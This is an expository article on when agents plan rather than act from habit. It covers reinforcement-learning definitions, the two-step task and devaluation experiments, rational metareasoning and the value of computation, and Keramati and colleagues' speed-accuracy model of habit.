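# When agents plan: the value of computation and cost-benefit theories of planning and habit

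## Planning, stored values and the test for habit

In the study of decision-making, planning means choosing an action by working out what it will lead to. The alternative is to act on something already stored, such as a routine. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) illustrates the difference with someone who has just moved house. This person can plan a new route home from work but, when deep in conversation with a friend, may take the usual turn towards the old address. They know the new address and the streets, but haven't stopped to think about the route.

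Thinking takes time and attention, and on any evening before the move it would have changed nothing. A family of theories from artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience roughly agrees that an agent should plan when the expected improvement in its decision is larger than the cost of planning. The value of computation is that improvement minus the cost. Kool, Cushman and Gershman apply the idea to people in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, proposing that planning takes control when the extra reward it earns over habit exceeds its cost.

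On the first evening after the move, the true value of computation is high because a few seconds of thought would save a long walk. But the walker cannot observe this value directly. Whatever process determines whether the walker thinks has to use an estimate, which may date from the years when the old route was the right one. If that estimate is too low, even a capable planner will walk to the old house. So to predict when agents will plan, a theory of when they ought to plan must also explain where the estimate comes from and how quickly it adjusts after a change.

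### Two ways to value an action

The exact definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. An action value, written Q, is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. An agent with accurate action values can choose the action with the highest value, but accurate values are hard to get.

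Model-free learning keeps one running number for each action and corrects it after every outcome:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward that followed action a, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent got and what it expected. If the stored value is 3, the reward is 5 and α is 0.5, the new value is 4. When an action leads to another situation, the agent adds to r the value it has stored for the next step, so value gradually spreads back from the reward to the actions that came before it. Daw, Niv and Dayan called this caching in their 2005 paper *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Cached behavior is a broader term for any action that comes from a stored value, response or procedure.

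In model-based control, or planning, the agent instead stores which action leads to which situation and what each situation is worth. When it has to choose, it uses this internal model to compute the value of each action by tracing possible futures and comparing their outcomes.

Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but learning a good one takes a lot of trial and error. Drummond and Niv explain that a cached value sums everything that usually follows an action, and the agent keeps no record of the separate outcomes. A commuter who hears that a road is closed therefore can't subtract that road from the stored value of the usual route. The value falls only through the prediction errors that occur when the commuter walks the route again and meets the barrier. A planner can change one entry in its model, which changes the value of every route that uses the road.

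This requires the planner to do more computation at the moment of choice. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences to compare. Daw and colleagues note that deep search takes time and memory and is also prone to error. Each further step adds noise, and an agent that skips branches to save effort may skip the one that matters. In a stable world, well-trained stored values can therefore be more accurate than a hurried search through a faulty model.

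When the world is stable and the agent has enough experience, the two methods also tend to settle on the same action, so it is hard to tell from sensible behavior which one the agent used. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that the two methods handle differently.

### The two-step task

Researchers testing human volunteers mostly use the two-step task. The version described here comes from *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016). Each choice always leads to the same destination, as in an earlier variant by Doll and colleagues. The cover story is about space travel, and a trial runs as follows.

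1. The trial opens at random in one of two starting states. Each has its own pair of spaceships: A and B in one, C and D in the other.
2. The participant has two seconds to pick a ship.
3. The ship flies to a planet, always the same one. Ships A and C go to the red planet, B and D to the purple planet.
4. An alien on the planet hands over between −4 and +5 points. The participant has nothing further to choose.
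5. The payoff on each planet drifts at random from trial to trial, so a planet that paid well a while ago may now cost points.

Participants practice beforehand until they know how the flights work. During the experiment, they only have to keep track of which planet currently gives rewards.

Suppose a participant has valued the red planet at 3, takes ship A there and collects 5 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, the red planet is now worth 4. The next trial offers ships C and D. A model-free learner updates only the actions just taken, so ship C keeps its old value. A planner works out that ship C goes to the red planet and values the ship at 4. Only the planner uses the reward from one starting state when choosing in the other. If ships A and B had come up again, the reward would have made both learners favour A more.

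Planning here means looking only one step ahead, along a known flight. Both learners use the same prediction-error rule to learn the same values for the planets, and they differ only in how they value the ships.

Real participants usually fall somewhere between the two, so researchers fit a mixture to their choices:

Qnet = w QMB + (1 − w) QMF

QMB is the value of a ship according to the planner, QMF is its value according to the model-free learner, and w is the planning weight, from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). In the example, suppose ship C has a stored value of 0 because the participant last flew it when the red planet was paying badly, and ship D has a stored value of 1, although the purple planet has since fallen to −1. Qnet is then 4w for ship C and 1 − 2w for ship D, so a participant will favor D if w is below one sixth and C if it is above. Another parameter sets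 how reliably the participant picks the ship with the higher Qnet.

The parameter w measures the relative influence of planned and cached values on a person's choices over a whole session, not the share of trials on which the person planned. Someone who plans fully on half the trials could have much the same w as someone who weights planned and cached values equally on every trial.

Kool and colleagues found in simulations that counting how often people return to a rewarding planet from the other pair of ships is a misleading substitute for model fitting. When a planet stays rewarding for long enough, a purely model-free learner has time to learn the right ship in both pairs, and then it too returns from either starting state. Fitting uses the full history of choices and rewards, but its estimates are still fairly noisy. When the same researchers simulated 200 agents with known parameters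 and fitted them, the true and recovered values of w correlated at 0.68, which is good enough for comparing groups but rather weak support for a claim about any one person.

In the original task, from 2011, a ship reached its usual planet on only 70 percent of trials, and the participant then chose between two aliens, each of whom gave a prize or nothing. Kool and colleagues simulated learners across the whole range of w and found that the planners earned no more than the rest. The task could therefore measure w, but it could not show whether people plan more when planning earns more reward. This problem prompted the redesign, which widened the range of payoffs, made them drift faster, sent each ship to the same planet every time, left one alien on each planet and replaced the all-or-nothing prizes with points. Together these changes strengthened the link between w and reward by a factor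 of about 230, which is why later experiments on stakes could build on the new task.

### Outcome devaluation

In an older test for habit, researchers train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward unwanted, and then see whether the animal keeps working for it. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, ran a version with 20 rats, and it shows each phase clearly.

In training, the rats pressed levers for sucrose pellets. Two levers were always available, and a signal of sound and light showed which one currently delivered pellets. Devaluation took place in different cages without levers. On three days the rats ate their fill of pellets, and then half were injected with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and half with a harmless salt solution. The rats that had fallen ill came to eat significantly fewer pellets. In the test, all the rats could press the levers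 again, but no pellets arrived. The two groups pressed at about the same rate.

A rat that plans should have stopped pressing the lever, because its model predicts that pressing delivers a pellet, and the rat now finds the pellet repellent. A cached value for pressing doesn't record which outcome the press produces. The rat became ill in another cage, long after any lever press, so the illness caused no prediction error that could update that value.

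This is also why the experimenter must withhold the pellets during the test. If pellets were delivered, a model-free rat would experience a nasty outcome after each press, the stored value of pressing would fall, and the rat would soon look just like a planner. Turner and Balleine later ran a test with pellets available again, and the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. This result also serves as a check that the devaluation had worked.

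Withholding feedback also creates a problem, because an animal that gets no reward will eventually stop responding, whatever controls its behavior. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that whether a behavior is judged a habit can therefore depend on how much of the test session a researcher analyzes.

The procedure can be adapted for people. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, had 90 online participants play two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver, at a cost of one cent per choice. After 200 trials, participants learned that the container for one color was full, so more coins of that color would earn them nothing. They then kept playing without seeing any outcomes. The sensible response was to skip the worthless game and save the cent. Many did, but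 another large group kept paying to play both games equally. Yet when the experimenters let everyone grab coins freely for four seconds, participants took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones.

### Model-free, habitual, insensitive to devaluation

The people who kept paying had not necessarily formed a habit, nor were they necessarily choosing by stored value. "Insensitive to devaluation" describes the result of a test. "Model-free" describes a computation, choice by stored reward value. "Habitual", in the traditional psychological sense, describes a direct link from a situation to a response, which needs no stored value. Daw and colleagues proposed that habits are model-free choices, and the proposal has been so influential that researchers often use "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues observe in *Re-aligning models of habitual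 and goal-directed decision-making*.

Model-free learning and habit can differ in practice. A participant in the two-step task with a w of 0 may abandon a ship after one bad payoff, which is model-free learning, but few people would call it a habit. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that researchers studying stimulus-response habits mostly keep rewards stable, while the standard test of model-free learning keeps changing them.

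Conversely, behavior can be insensitive to devaluation even when no cached reward drives it. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig built a model that reproduces this insensitivity, in which an action grows stronger because the agent has taken it recently, regardless of the outcome. If habits work like this, w does not measure them. Fits of the two-step task typically capture the tendency to repeat actions with separate "stickiness" parameters, as Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) do in *When models matter*, so w compares two kinds of choice that both depend on value.

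Insensitivity also does not prove a habit of either kind, because it is a null result, a failure to find a difference between two groups or conditions. Turner and Balleine warn that a confused animal will produce it too, and Watson and colleagues add that it can come from small samples or from subjects that never learned which action led to which outcome. Sometimes the devaluation itself fails. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) found that habit-like responding was more common among people for whom the outcome had not really lost its value. Turner and Balleine's own evidence is stronger than a null result, because their rats kept choosing the lever that matched the current signal throughout the test, which confused rats would not have managed.

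Gillan and colleagues could check how far the two measures agree because their coin games were themselves two-step tasks, of the older 70 percent kind. Participants who had planned more while learning were more sensitive to devaluation afterwards. Each additional standard deviation of planning was associated with a sensitivity score 1.26 points higher, where 0 meant no adjustment and 10 meant complete adjustment. The strength of model-free learning did not predict sensitivity (0.18, well within chance), and a second experiment with 95 new participants gave the same pattern. A low score on either test is reasonable evidence that planning did not control a person's choices, but a different experiment is needed to find out what did.

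## Rational metareasoning: choosing computations by their expected value

The players who kept paying for worthless coins could have saved a cent per choice by thinking about what the coins were for. A devaluation test can show that they kept paying but not that they were wrong to, because it doesn't measure the time and effort that thinking takes. Rational metareasoning is an attempt to measure the saving and the effort on one scale.

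In rational metareasoning, a computation, such as imagining where a left turn leads, counts as an action that changes the agent's beliefs but not the outside world. It earns no reward itself, so it is valuable only if it may lead to a better external action. The rule that the benefit of planning must exceed its cost then applies to each computation separately.

### From buying information to buying thought

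The idea grew out of a method that the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out in 1966 for calculating how much a decision maker should pay someone else for information before making a choice. Sezener (2018) points out in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that thinking raises the same problem, except that the agent produces the information itself.

According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good called the resulting standard Type II rationality. Unlike Type I, it takes into account the resources that reasoning uses.

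No real agent can fully meet the Type I standard of taking the best action at every instant, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

Much of the early work was about medicine, where the harm from delay is easy to see. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, split the value of a computation into the benefit of a better answer and the harm done by waiting for it. In his example, a patient in intensive care gasps for breath while a computer refines a probability. The net value of the computation rises as the answer improves, then falls once the delay does more harm than the extra precision does good, so the best time to stop is at the peak. Horvitz also gave an early argument for acting on stored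 behavior, at least for machines. A stored default rule is available almost at once but never improves. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the default can be the better choice, even though a full calculation would eventually give better advice.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through such a case. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator would needlessly expose her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program estimates the probability of failure from a network of 37 linked medical variables, but the choice of treatment depends only on whether that probability is above a threshold. The program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and in a typical run on a computer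 of the time, the gap between them halved every 36 seconds. In some sample cases, the estimate crossed the threshold well before the full calculation would have finished.

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a general theory in which each step of a search, such as examining one more position in a game, is a decision with its own value.

All of these researchers wanted to build better machines, but Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the theory into a hypothesis about people. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, models human thinking as the best use of limited time and computing capacity, taking into account the time and computation that thinking requires. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), which Lieder and Griffiths co-wrote, gives a reason to expect people to use these resources well. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry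 Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, it examined 200 million positions per second, while he examined about three per second. Kasparov must have been very selective about what to think about, although an ability to judge positions more accurately would also explain some of the difference.

### The value of computation

Write b for the agent's current beliefs and U(b) for the expected reward of the action that looks best given those beliefs. The value of a computation c is then

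VOC(c, b) = E[V(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b′ stands for the beliefs the agent will hold after the computation. The agent can't know them in advance, so it averages over the possible results (written E). V(b′) is the value of continuing from there in the best way, either by acting or by computing more, at a further cost. If c is the last computation, V(b′) equals U(b′).

Suppose an agent has stored values of 10 for action A and 8 for action B. Planning would reveal what B is really worth: 14 with a chance of 1/4, or 6 with a chance of 3/4. Without planning, the agent takes A and expects 10. If it plans and finds that B is worth 14, it switches and gains 4 points. If it finds that B is worth 6, it stays with A and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore

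1/4 × (14 − 10) + 3/4 × 0 = 1 point

If the agent loses 1.2 points by planning, the VOC is −0.2 and it should take A without planning, even though it will miss a better option one time in four.

If the payoffs of only this choice were five times larger, A would be worth 50 and B would be worth 70 or 30, so the gain from planning would be 1/4 × 20 = 5 points. The cost would still be 1.2, so the VOC would be 3.8 and the agent should plan. If everything else the agent could do with its time were also five times as valuable, planning might cost more too.

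The stored value of B in this example is the correct average, since 1/4 × 14 + 3/4 × 6 = 8. Planning can still help because it tells the agent whether B is worth 14 or 6 before it chooses, so it can choose differently in each case. If B were worth either 9 or 7, planning would still resolve the uncertainty, but the agent would take A either way and gain nothing from planning.

An agent that simply tries to reduce its uncertainty can therefore choose its computations very badly. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how bad these choices can be. In the proof, an agent has to guess two unknown facts. One is a fair coin flip, and a wrong guess about it causes almost no loss. The other is much more likely to turn out one way than the other, but a wrong guess about it causes a large loss. Suppose the second fact has a 10 percent chance of going the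 unlikely way, and a wrong guess about it causes 100 times the loss of a wrong guess about the coin. Looking at the coin yields more than twice as many bits of information, but looking at the second fact reduces the expected loss by 20 times as much.

In the standard theory, a computation never has negative value before its cost is subtracted, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it was already going to do. Tuisov's proof measures the gain by the agent's own probabilities and assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it finds. Real agents may not meet these conditions. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that the assumption of best use fails for agents built on language models, and that extra computation can make their decisions worse even when it has no cost. The same could happen to any planner that trusts a faulty model over a good stored value.

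An out-of-date estimate, like that of the walker who has just moved house, also enters the formula through the agent's own probabilities. In the A/B example, the out-of-date estimate would be the chance of 1/4. Tuisov lists a version of this problem among the framework's limits, noting that an agent with a wrong model of its computations may rank them wrongly.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

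An agent rarely has just one computation available, and what it learns from one affects whether the next is worthwhile. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws a contrast with choosing a strategy for each of several unrelated problems, where one choice has no effect on the next. In planning, the value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on which other branches the agent will go on to explore. Researchers therefore describe thinking as a decision problem of its own, one level above the choice of external action. This metalevel decision problem has four parts:

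- **Belief states.** Each one records what the agent currently believes about the value of its actions.
- **Computations.** Each one moves the agent to a new belief state, with probabilities that depend on what it believes now.
- **A stop action.** The agent stops thinking and takes the external action that looks best.
- **A cost** for every computation.

The agent wants the highest expected value of U(final beliefs) − total cost of thinking. An ideal agent compares stopping with every available computation, each time assuming that it will continue in the best way afterwards:

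V(b) = max { U(b), max over c of (E[V(b′)] − cost(c)) }

The agent stops computing as soon as no computation has a positive value of computation (VOC). If stopping is the best first move, it acts on its stored values.

Callaway and colleagues tested their methods on a very small problem of this kind. An agent has to predict, for example, whether a stock will go up or down, and earns 1 point if right and loses 1 if wrong. Each computation yields one piece of evidence for "up" or "down", so two running counts are enough to describe the agent's beliefs. The agent can do at most 29 computations before it has to answer. The problem is small enough for a computer to solve exactly by working backwards from the last possible step.

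Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything would gain the agent at most 1 point and each computation costs 0.1, it will perform at most ten computations on average. On any one occasion, though, it may think for much longer, and the total cost may even exceed what the decision was worth. This can happen when the evidence keeps coming out evenly balanced, which returns the agent to where it started every few steps. Since it can't recover the cost of earlier steps, another step is as worthwhile as it was at the beginning.

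### Looking one step ahead

Finding V(b′) means working through everything the agent might think next, and everything after that. Russell and Wefald avoided this with a single-step assumption, also called the myopic or meta-greedy approximation: value each computation as if it were the last. The formula becomes

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

The A/B calculation above used this version, which was exact because there was only one thing to find out. Now suppose that B is worth 14 if two conditions both hold and 6 otherwise. Each condition has a 1/2 chance of holding, and the chance that B is worth 14 is still 1/4. The agent can check the conditions separately and loses 0.6 points for each check, so it loses 1.2 for checking both, as before.

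If the agent checks one condition and it fails, B is worth 6 and the agent takes A. If the condition holds, B is worth 14 or 6 with equal probability. The average is 10, the same as A, so switching gains nothing. Since neither result improves the decision, the myopic value of the first check is −0.6, and a myopic agent never starts checking.

An agent that looks two steps ahead takes into account that it can stop if the first check fails. This happens half the time, at a cost of 0.6 points. Otherwise the agent makes the second check too, which brings the total to 1.2. The average cost is therefore 0.9 points, while the expected gain is still 1 point, so the true VOC of the first check is 0.1 and the agent should make it. Planning is worthwhile here only because the agent can stop halfway. If it had to commit to both checks at the start, the cost of 1.2 points would exceed the expected gain.

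Callaway and colleagues give a more practical case. An emergency manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and failing to evacuate a city that needed it would be disastrous. A single simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, whatever its result, but two or more could be. A myopic manager, who considers only the benefit of the next simulation, would see no point in running the first. The myopic approximation is exact when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before, but otherwise it leads to too little thinking.

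Hay and colleagues proved that whenever an agent should think under the myopic rule, it should also think under the ideal rule. A myopic agent may therefore stop thinking too early, but it never starts thinking when it should not. As a result, an agent that judges each step of planning separately will fall back on its stored values more often than it should, even if all its beliefs are correct.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello still relied on it, and soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

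### Why exact metareasoning is impractical

Deciding whether to think also requires thinking. If that decision takes time, the agent should ask whether making it is worth the time, and so on without end. Horvitz noticed this regress in 1987 and concluded that designers would have to set a limit on metalevel effort by experiment or rule of thumb.

The most precise results come from *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015). They considered an agent that can either follow its current plan or pause to improve it at every step, while the world keeps changing, like a Mars rover deliberating as a sandstorm approaches. They proved that deciding optimally when to pause is at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem with the agent's own planning method, so the extra work may be large but does not grow exponentially with the work of planning.

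Despite this result, Lin and colleagues judged optimal metareasoning to be "utterly impractical". Deciding when to plan still takes appreciably more computation than planning, so the agent has to decide how to divide its time between the two, which starts the regress. The agent may also have to run its planner to the end to set up the metalevel problem, and by then it already has the answer and no longer needs to decide whether to plan. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of its planning will go. If it doesn't, it has to learn this from experience, which makes the problem harder.

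Sezener goes further and argues that in many settings perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none, because an agent that planned without metareasoning would reach the same solution with less computation. He compares this to training a neural network, where many slightly wrong adjustments that each take little computation usually work better than a few perfect ones. A little metareasoning can work better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

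One way to stop the regress is to make the top level so cheap that nobody needs to deliberate about it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, did this with a formula. Suppose the quality of an answer after t seconds of thought is 1 − e^(−kt), so that it improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and each second of delay costs c. The best time to stop is

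t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, it should think for only 2.23 seconds, and once c reaches k it should act immediately. Horvitz and Breese also count the small, fixed time it takes to evaluate the formula (0.01 seconds in their example). This method works as long as somebody has already supplied the right k and c. It stops the regress, but the agent now depends on two stored numbers that can go out of date.

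Other approximations keep the metalevel problem but simplify it. Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of computations ahead but considers only computations about one action at a time, so the agent can solve a separate small problem for each action. In simulations with 25 options, this rule clearly beat the myopic one, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. They also used rough upper limits on the value of further simulation to control a program that plays Go on a small board. At 10,000 simulated games per move, this program won 64 percent of matches against a version with a standard search rule. Callaway and colleagues object that the blinkered rule is hard to scale up and does not apply directly to planning, where one computation can bear on many actions.

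Their own method starts from two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate, the myopic value and the value of perfect information. The myopic value is generally too low because it ignores later computations. The value of perfect information is generally too high because it assumes the agent can learn everything at once and for free. In the example with two conditions, the myopic value is 0 and the value of perfect information is 1, before costs. The method takes a weighted average of such quantities, subtracts a multiple of the cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error to maximize the agent's earnings. On the up-or-down prediction problem, it earned at most 5.2 percent less than the ideal agent. Where more than one computation was worthwhile, it earned about 20 percent more than the myopic rule on average. Because the agent estimates the value of computation with a formula tuned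 on past problems, it can choose poorly when the problems change.

Sezener distinguishes two values of a computation, based on how much the agent will think later. The "static" value applies if the agent will never compute anything again, and the "dynamic" value applies if it will be able to compute without limit. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. He argues that earlier methods treat the value of each action as fixed, although in planning an action becomes more valuable if the agent will think carefully about what to do after it. In tests on peg solitaire and artificial decision trees, search programs based on his values did at least about as well as the best alternatives.

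### Can a theory with free costs be wrong?

Nobody can observe the cost of thinking directly, so the theory looks too easy to defend. A theorist can explain why a person planned by assuming the cost was low, or why they didn't by assuming it was high. If theorists choose the cost afterwards for each person and occasion, the theory is compatible with any behavior, and calling the behavior resource-rational adds nothing to the description.

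This objection succeeds only against a theorist who sets a new cost for every choice. If the cost stays the same while the stakes change, some choices can contradict the theory. In the A/B example, an agent that refuses to plan for an expected gain of 1 point must have a planning cost of at least 1. If it does plan for a gain of 5, its cost is at most 5. Any cost between 1 and 5 fits both choices, so they are a weak test. But no single cost can explain an agent that plans for the gain of 1 and refuses to plan for the gain of 5.

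The agent's beliefs can also make a refusal to plan rational. An agent that refuses to plan at the higher stakes may think it has only a 1/20 chance of finding something better. The expected gain is then 1/20 × 20 = 1 point, which is less than the cost of 1.2, so refusing is rational. A proper test has to establish both what the agent believes about the benefits of planning and what planning costs it.

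Researchers can measure much of this in machines. Horvitz and colleagues timed how quickly their program narrowed its bounds, and Horvitz worked with physicians to find out how they valued speed against accuracy. In experiments with people, researchers can instead set the cost of planning themselves. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) recruited 208 people online to steer a spider through a maze for points, each worth 0.2 cents. The points at each location were hidden until the player clicked on it, and every click cost points. Each click stood for one step of planning. The experimenters varied the cost and likely benefit of clicking over 35 rounds and counted the clicks in each round.

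| Price of a click | Hidden rewards from −1,000 to 100 | Hidden rewards from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.69 | 2.59 |
| 5 points | 5.58 | 0.64 |

People clicked far more when the hidden rewards were large. A higher price per click sharply reduced clicking when the rewards were small, but made no significant difference when they were large. He and colleagues had expected the higher price to slow the growth in planning, and they explain the result by pointing out that the benefit far outweighed either price. Explanations like this are usually open to the objection, but this one can be checked, because a few points per click are trivial next to a possible loss of 1,000.

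With practice, people also came to click more in the mazes with large rewards and less in those with small ones. So they began with an inaccurate estimate of how useful planning would be and revised it as they played.

The researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked, on the grounds that they had not planned. This may have removed some good decisions from the analysis, because not clicking could be the right choice when rewards were small and each click deducted many points. For example, uncovering one reward before choosing between two otherwise equal paths would gain 2 points on average, but the click would deduct 5. Any excluded players in that condition may have understood this from the start.

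The price per click also doesn't include the effort of remembering the numbers and adding them up, which no one has measured. If that effort is roughly the same across conditions, it can't explain why people clicked less when clicks cost more. But it could explain why they clicked less, or more, than an ideal player would at a given price. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to the cost of planning than that they plan the right amount.

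## Planning only when the time is worth it: the speed-accuracy theory of habit

In the spider maze, the experimenters set the price of each step of planning, but a rat at a lever has no such price to go by. It would have to estimate what it would gain and lose by planning, and do so faster than it could plan. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an animal can make both estimates from what it has already learned through reward. In their model, habit is fast but adapts slowly, planning is accurate but takes time, and the animal plans only when the extra accuracy is worth more than the time.

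Rats learning a maze pause at a fork and turn their heads towards one arm and then the other before they choose. After long training they do this much less. Keramati and colleagues interpret the pauses as planning and their decline as the change to habit. The earlier model of Daw and colleagues does not explain why decisions get faster. In that model, the planning and habit systems both compute a value at every choice and the more certain estimate determines what the animal does, so a decision takes as long after training as before.

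### Benefit and cost

The habitual learner in this model represents each action's value as a bell curve (a normal distribution) rather than a single number. The mean is the current estimate, and the width shows how uncertain that estimate is. Prediction errors move the mean, and experience usually narrows the curve. Some uncertainty always remains, because the learner assumes that values may drift and gradually discounts old evidence.

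Suppose the agent could find out that the true value of an action is x. This would help only if it changed the agent's choice, which can happen in two cases:

- **The action currently looks best.** If x is below the stored value of the second-best action, the agent switches and gains the difference, Q(second best) − x.
- **The action does not look best.** If x is above the stored value of the best action, the agent switches to it and gains x − Q(best).

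Otherwise the gain is zero. The agent doesn't know x, but the bell curve gives a probability for every possible x, so it can average the gain over all of them. This average is the value of perfect information, or VPI. Viejo, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning*, write out the formula for a bell curve, which amounts to

VPI = σ × φ(d/σ) − d × Φ(−d/σ)

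Here σ is the standard deviation of the action's curve, and d is the gap between its mean and the mean of the rival action. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, the VPI is 0.79. If experience reduces the standard deviation to 1, the VPI falls below 0.01, because the agent is now almost certain which action is better. But if the two means are equal, the VPI is still 0.40 at a standard deviation of 1.

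The cost of planning is the reward the agent could have earned in the same time by acting on habit. The model calculates this as R̄ × τ, where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, with recent rewards counting most, and τ is the time that planning takes. The agent plans for an action a only if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

For any action that fails this test, it uses the mean of the stored curve. It then usually chooses the action with the higher value.

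In the A/B example, the VPI of B is 1 point, the expected gain, and the VPI of A is zero, because its stored value is certain. An agent that earns 0.6 points per second would give up 1.2 points during two seconds of planning, so it takes A without planning.

The comparison is quick because the means and widths are already in memory when the choice comes up. The agent does the heavier calculations that update them only after it has acted. This avoids the regress of deciding whether to decide, much as Horvitz and Breese's formula did, except that the agent learns its own numbers. A richer environment should also make an animal plan less, because it raises R̄. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals this average.

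### Why the overtrained agent keeps pressing

In the main simulation, an agent could press a lever or enter a food magazine. Only pressing and then entering earned a reward, which was worth 1. Each trial ended when the agent got the reward, and agents trained for either 40 or 240 trials. Keramati and colleagues then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1 in the planner's model, to represent food paired with poison. They left the stored action values unchanged, since the agent neither pressed nor entered during this phase. No food arrived during the test, as in experiments with rats.

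After 40 trials, the curves for the two actions still overlapped a lot and the VPI was above the cost, so the agent was still planning when the food changed. Its probability of pressing dropped at once to 50 percent, the same as for the alternative. The agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, because its curves had moved apart and the VPI had fallen below the cost. When the food changed, it kept pressing at nearly the same rate.

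Adams first found this pattern in rats, which are sensitive to devaluation after moderate training and insensitive after extensive training. Viejo, Girard and Khamassi (2016) reimplemented the model in *[Re] Speed/accuracy trade-off between the habitual and the goal-directed process* and reproduced the result. However, the simulated effect is small. Before devaluation, the agent pressed on at most 60 percent of its choices, so a return to 50 percent is a drop of at most ten percentage points. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to their settings for exploration and for the weight of future rewards. They report that other settings change when habit takes over but not the overall pattern. The model therefore predicts that habit will replace planning in this task, but not how many trials a real rat would need.

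Later in the test, the overtrained agent starts planning again, for two reasons. With no food arriving, its average reward falls towards zero, so it gives up less reward by taking time to plan. The stored value of pressing also falls, which brings it closer to the value of the alternative and raises the VPI. Once the VPI exceeds the reward lost by planning, the agent consults its model, finds that the food is now bad, and presses less.

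Both changes come from the missing food, so they would also occur in an agent that still liked the food. The devaluation makes no difference until planning has resumed for other reasons. If rats work this way, they would act from habit early in a test session and plan later, which would explain why the result can depend on how much of the session a researcher analyzes. The model also predicts that after devaluation, overtrained animals will begin to take longer over their choices, but only after a delay, while moderately trained animals will take as long as before.

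Surprising outcomes can also restart planning. Pessiglione and colleagues had people learn by trial and error whether to touch a screen when each of two symbols appeared, then reversed the rule without warning. People took longer to start responding while they were searching for the rule, at the beginning and again after the reversal. In the simulation, several surprises make the stored values uncertain again, which raises the VPI. General hesitation is a less likely explanation, because the movement itself took the same time throughout. The model only partly reproduces Hick's law, the classic finding that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. It correctly predicts that the effect disappears with practice, but its planning time grows linearly with the number of options.

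Viejo, Khamassi and colleagues tested the rule against other models in 14 people, who learned which finger to press for each of three colored circles. The researchers fitted the models to each person's choices and reaction times. A version of the rule that replaced planning with a search through recent memories fit best for two participants. A weighted mixture of memory and habit fit best for three, and the researchers' own model for nine. These counts are rough, because the best model changed in 30 percent of the refits that left out a quarter of the data. Still, they give little reason to think that most people follow this rule.

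### Two options of similar value

The model predicts that some behavior will never become habitual. In one experiment, rats were trained for a long time with two levers available at once, one for food pellets and the other for sucrose solution, and they worked equally hard for both. When the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats immediately favored the other lever. The simulated agent did the same after 240 training trials. Its bell curves for the two levers kept overlapping because the foods were equally valuable, and they stayed wide because the agent gradually discounted old evidence. The VPI therefore stayed above the cost, and the agent never stopped planning.

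If one food were clearly better, the curves would separate and habit would take over, because the agent would no longer need exact values to know which lever to press. Keramati and colleagues compared their predictions with those of Daw and colleagues' uncertainty model and a theory by Dickinson. Dickinson's theory holds that behavior stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets.

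| Choice after long training | Keramati and colleagues | Daw and colleagues | Dickinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewarded action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Planning | Habit or planning | Habit |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Planning | Planning | Planning |
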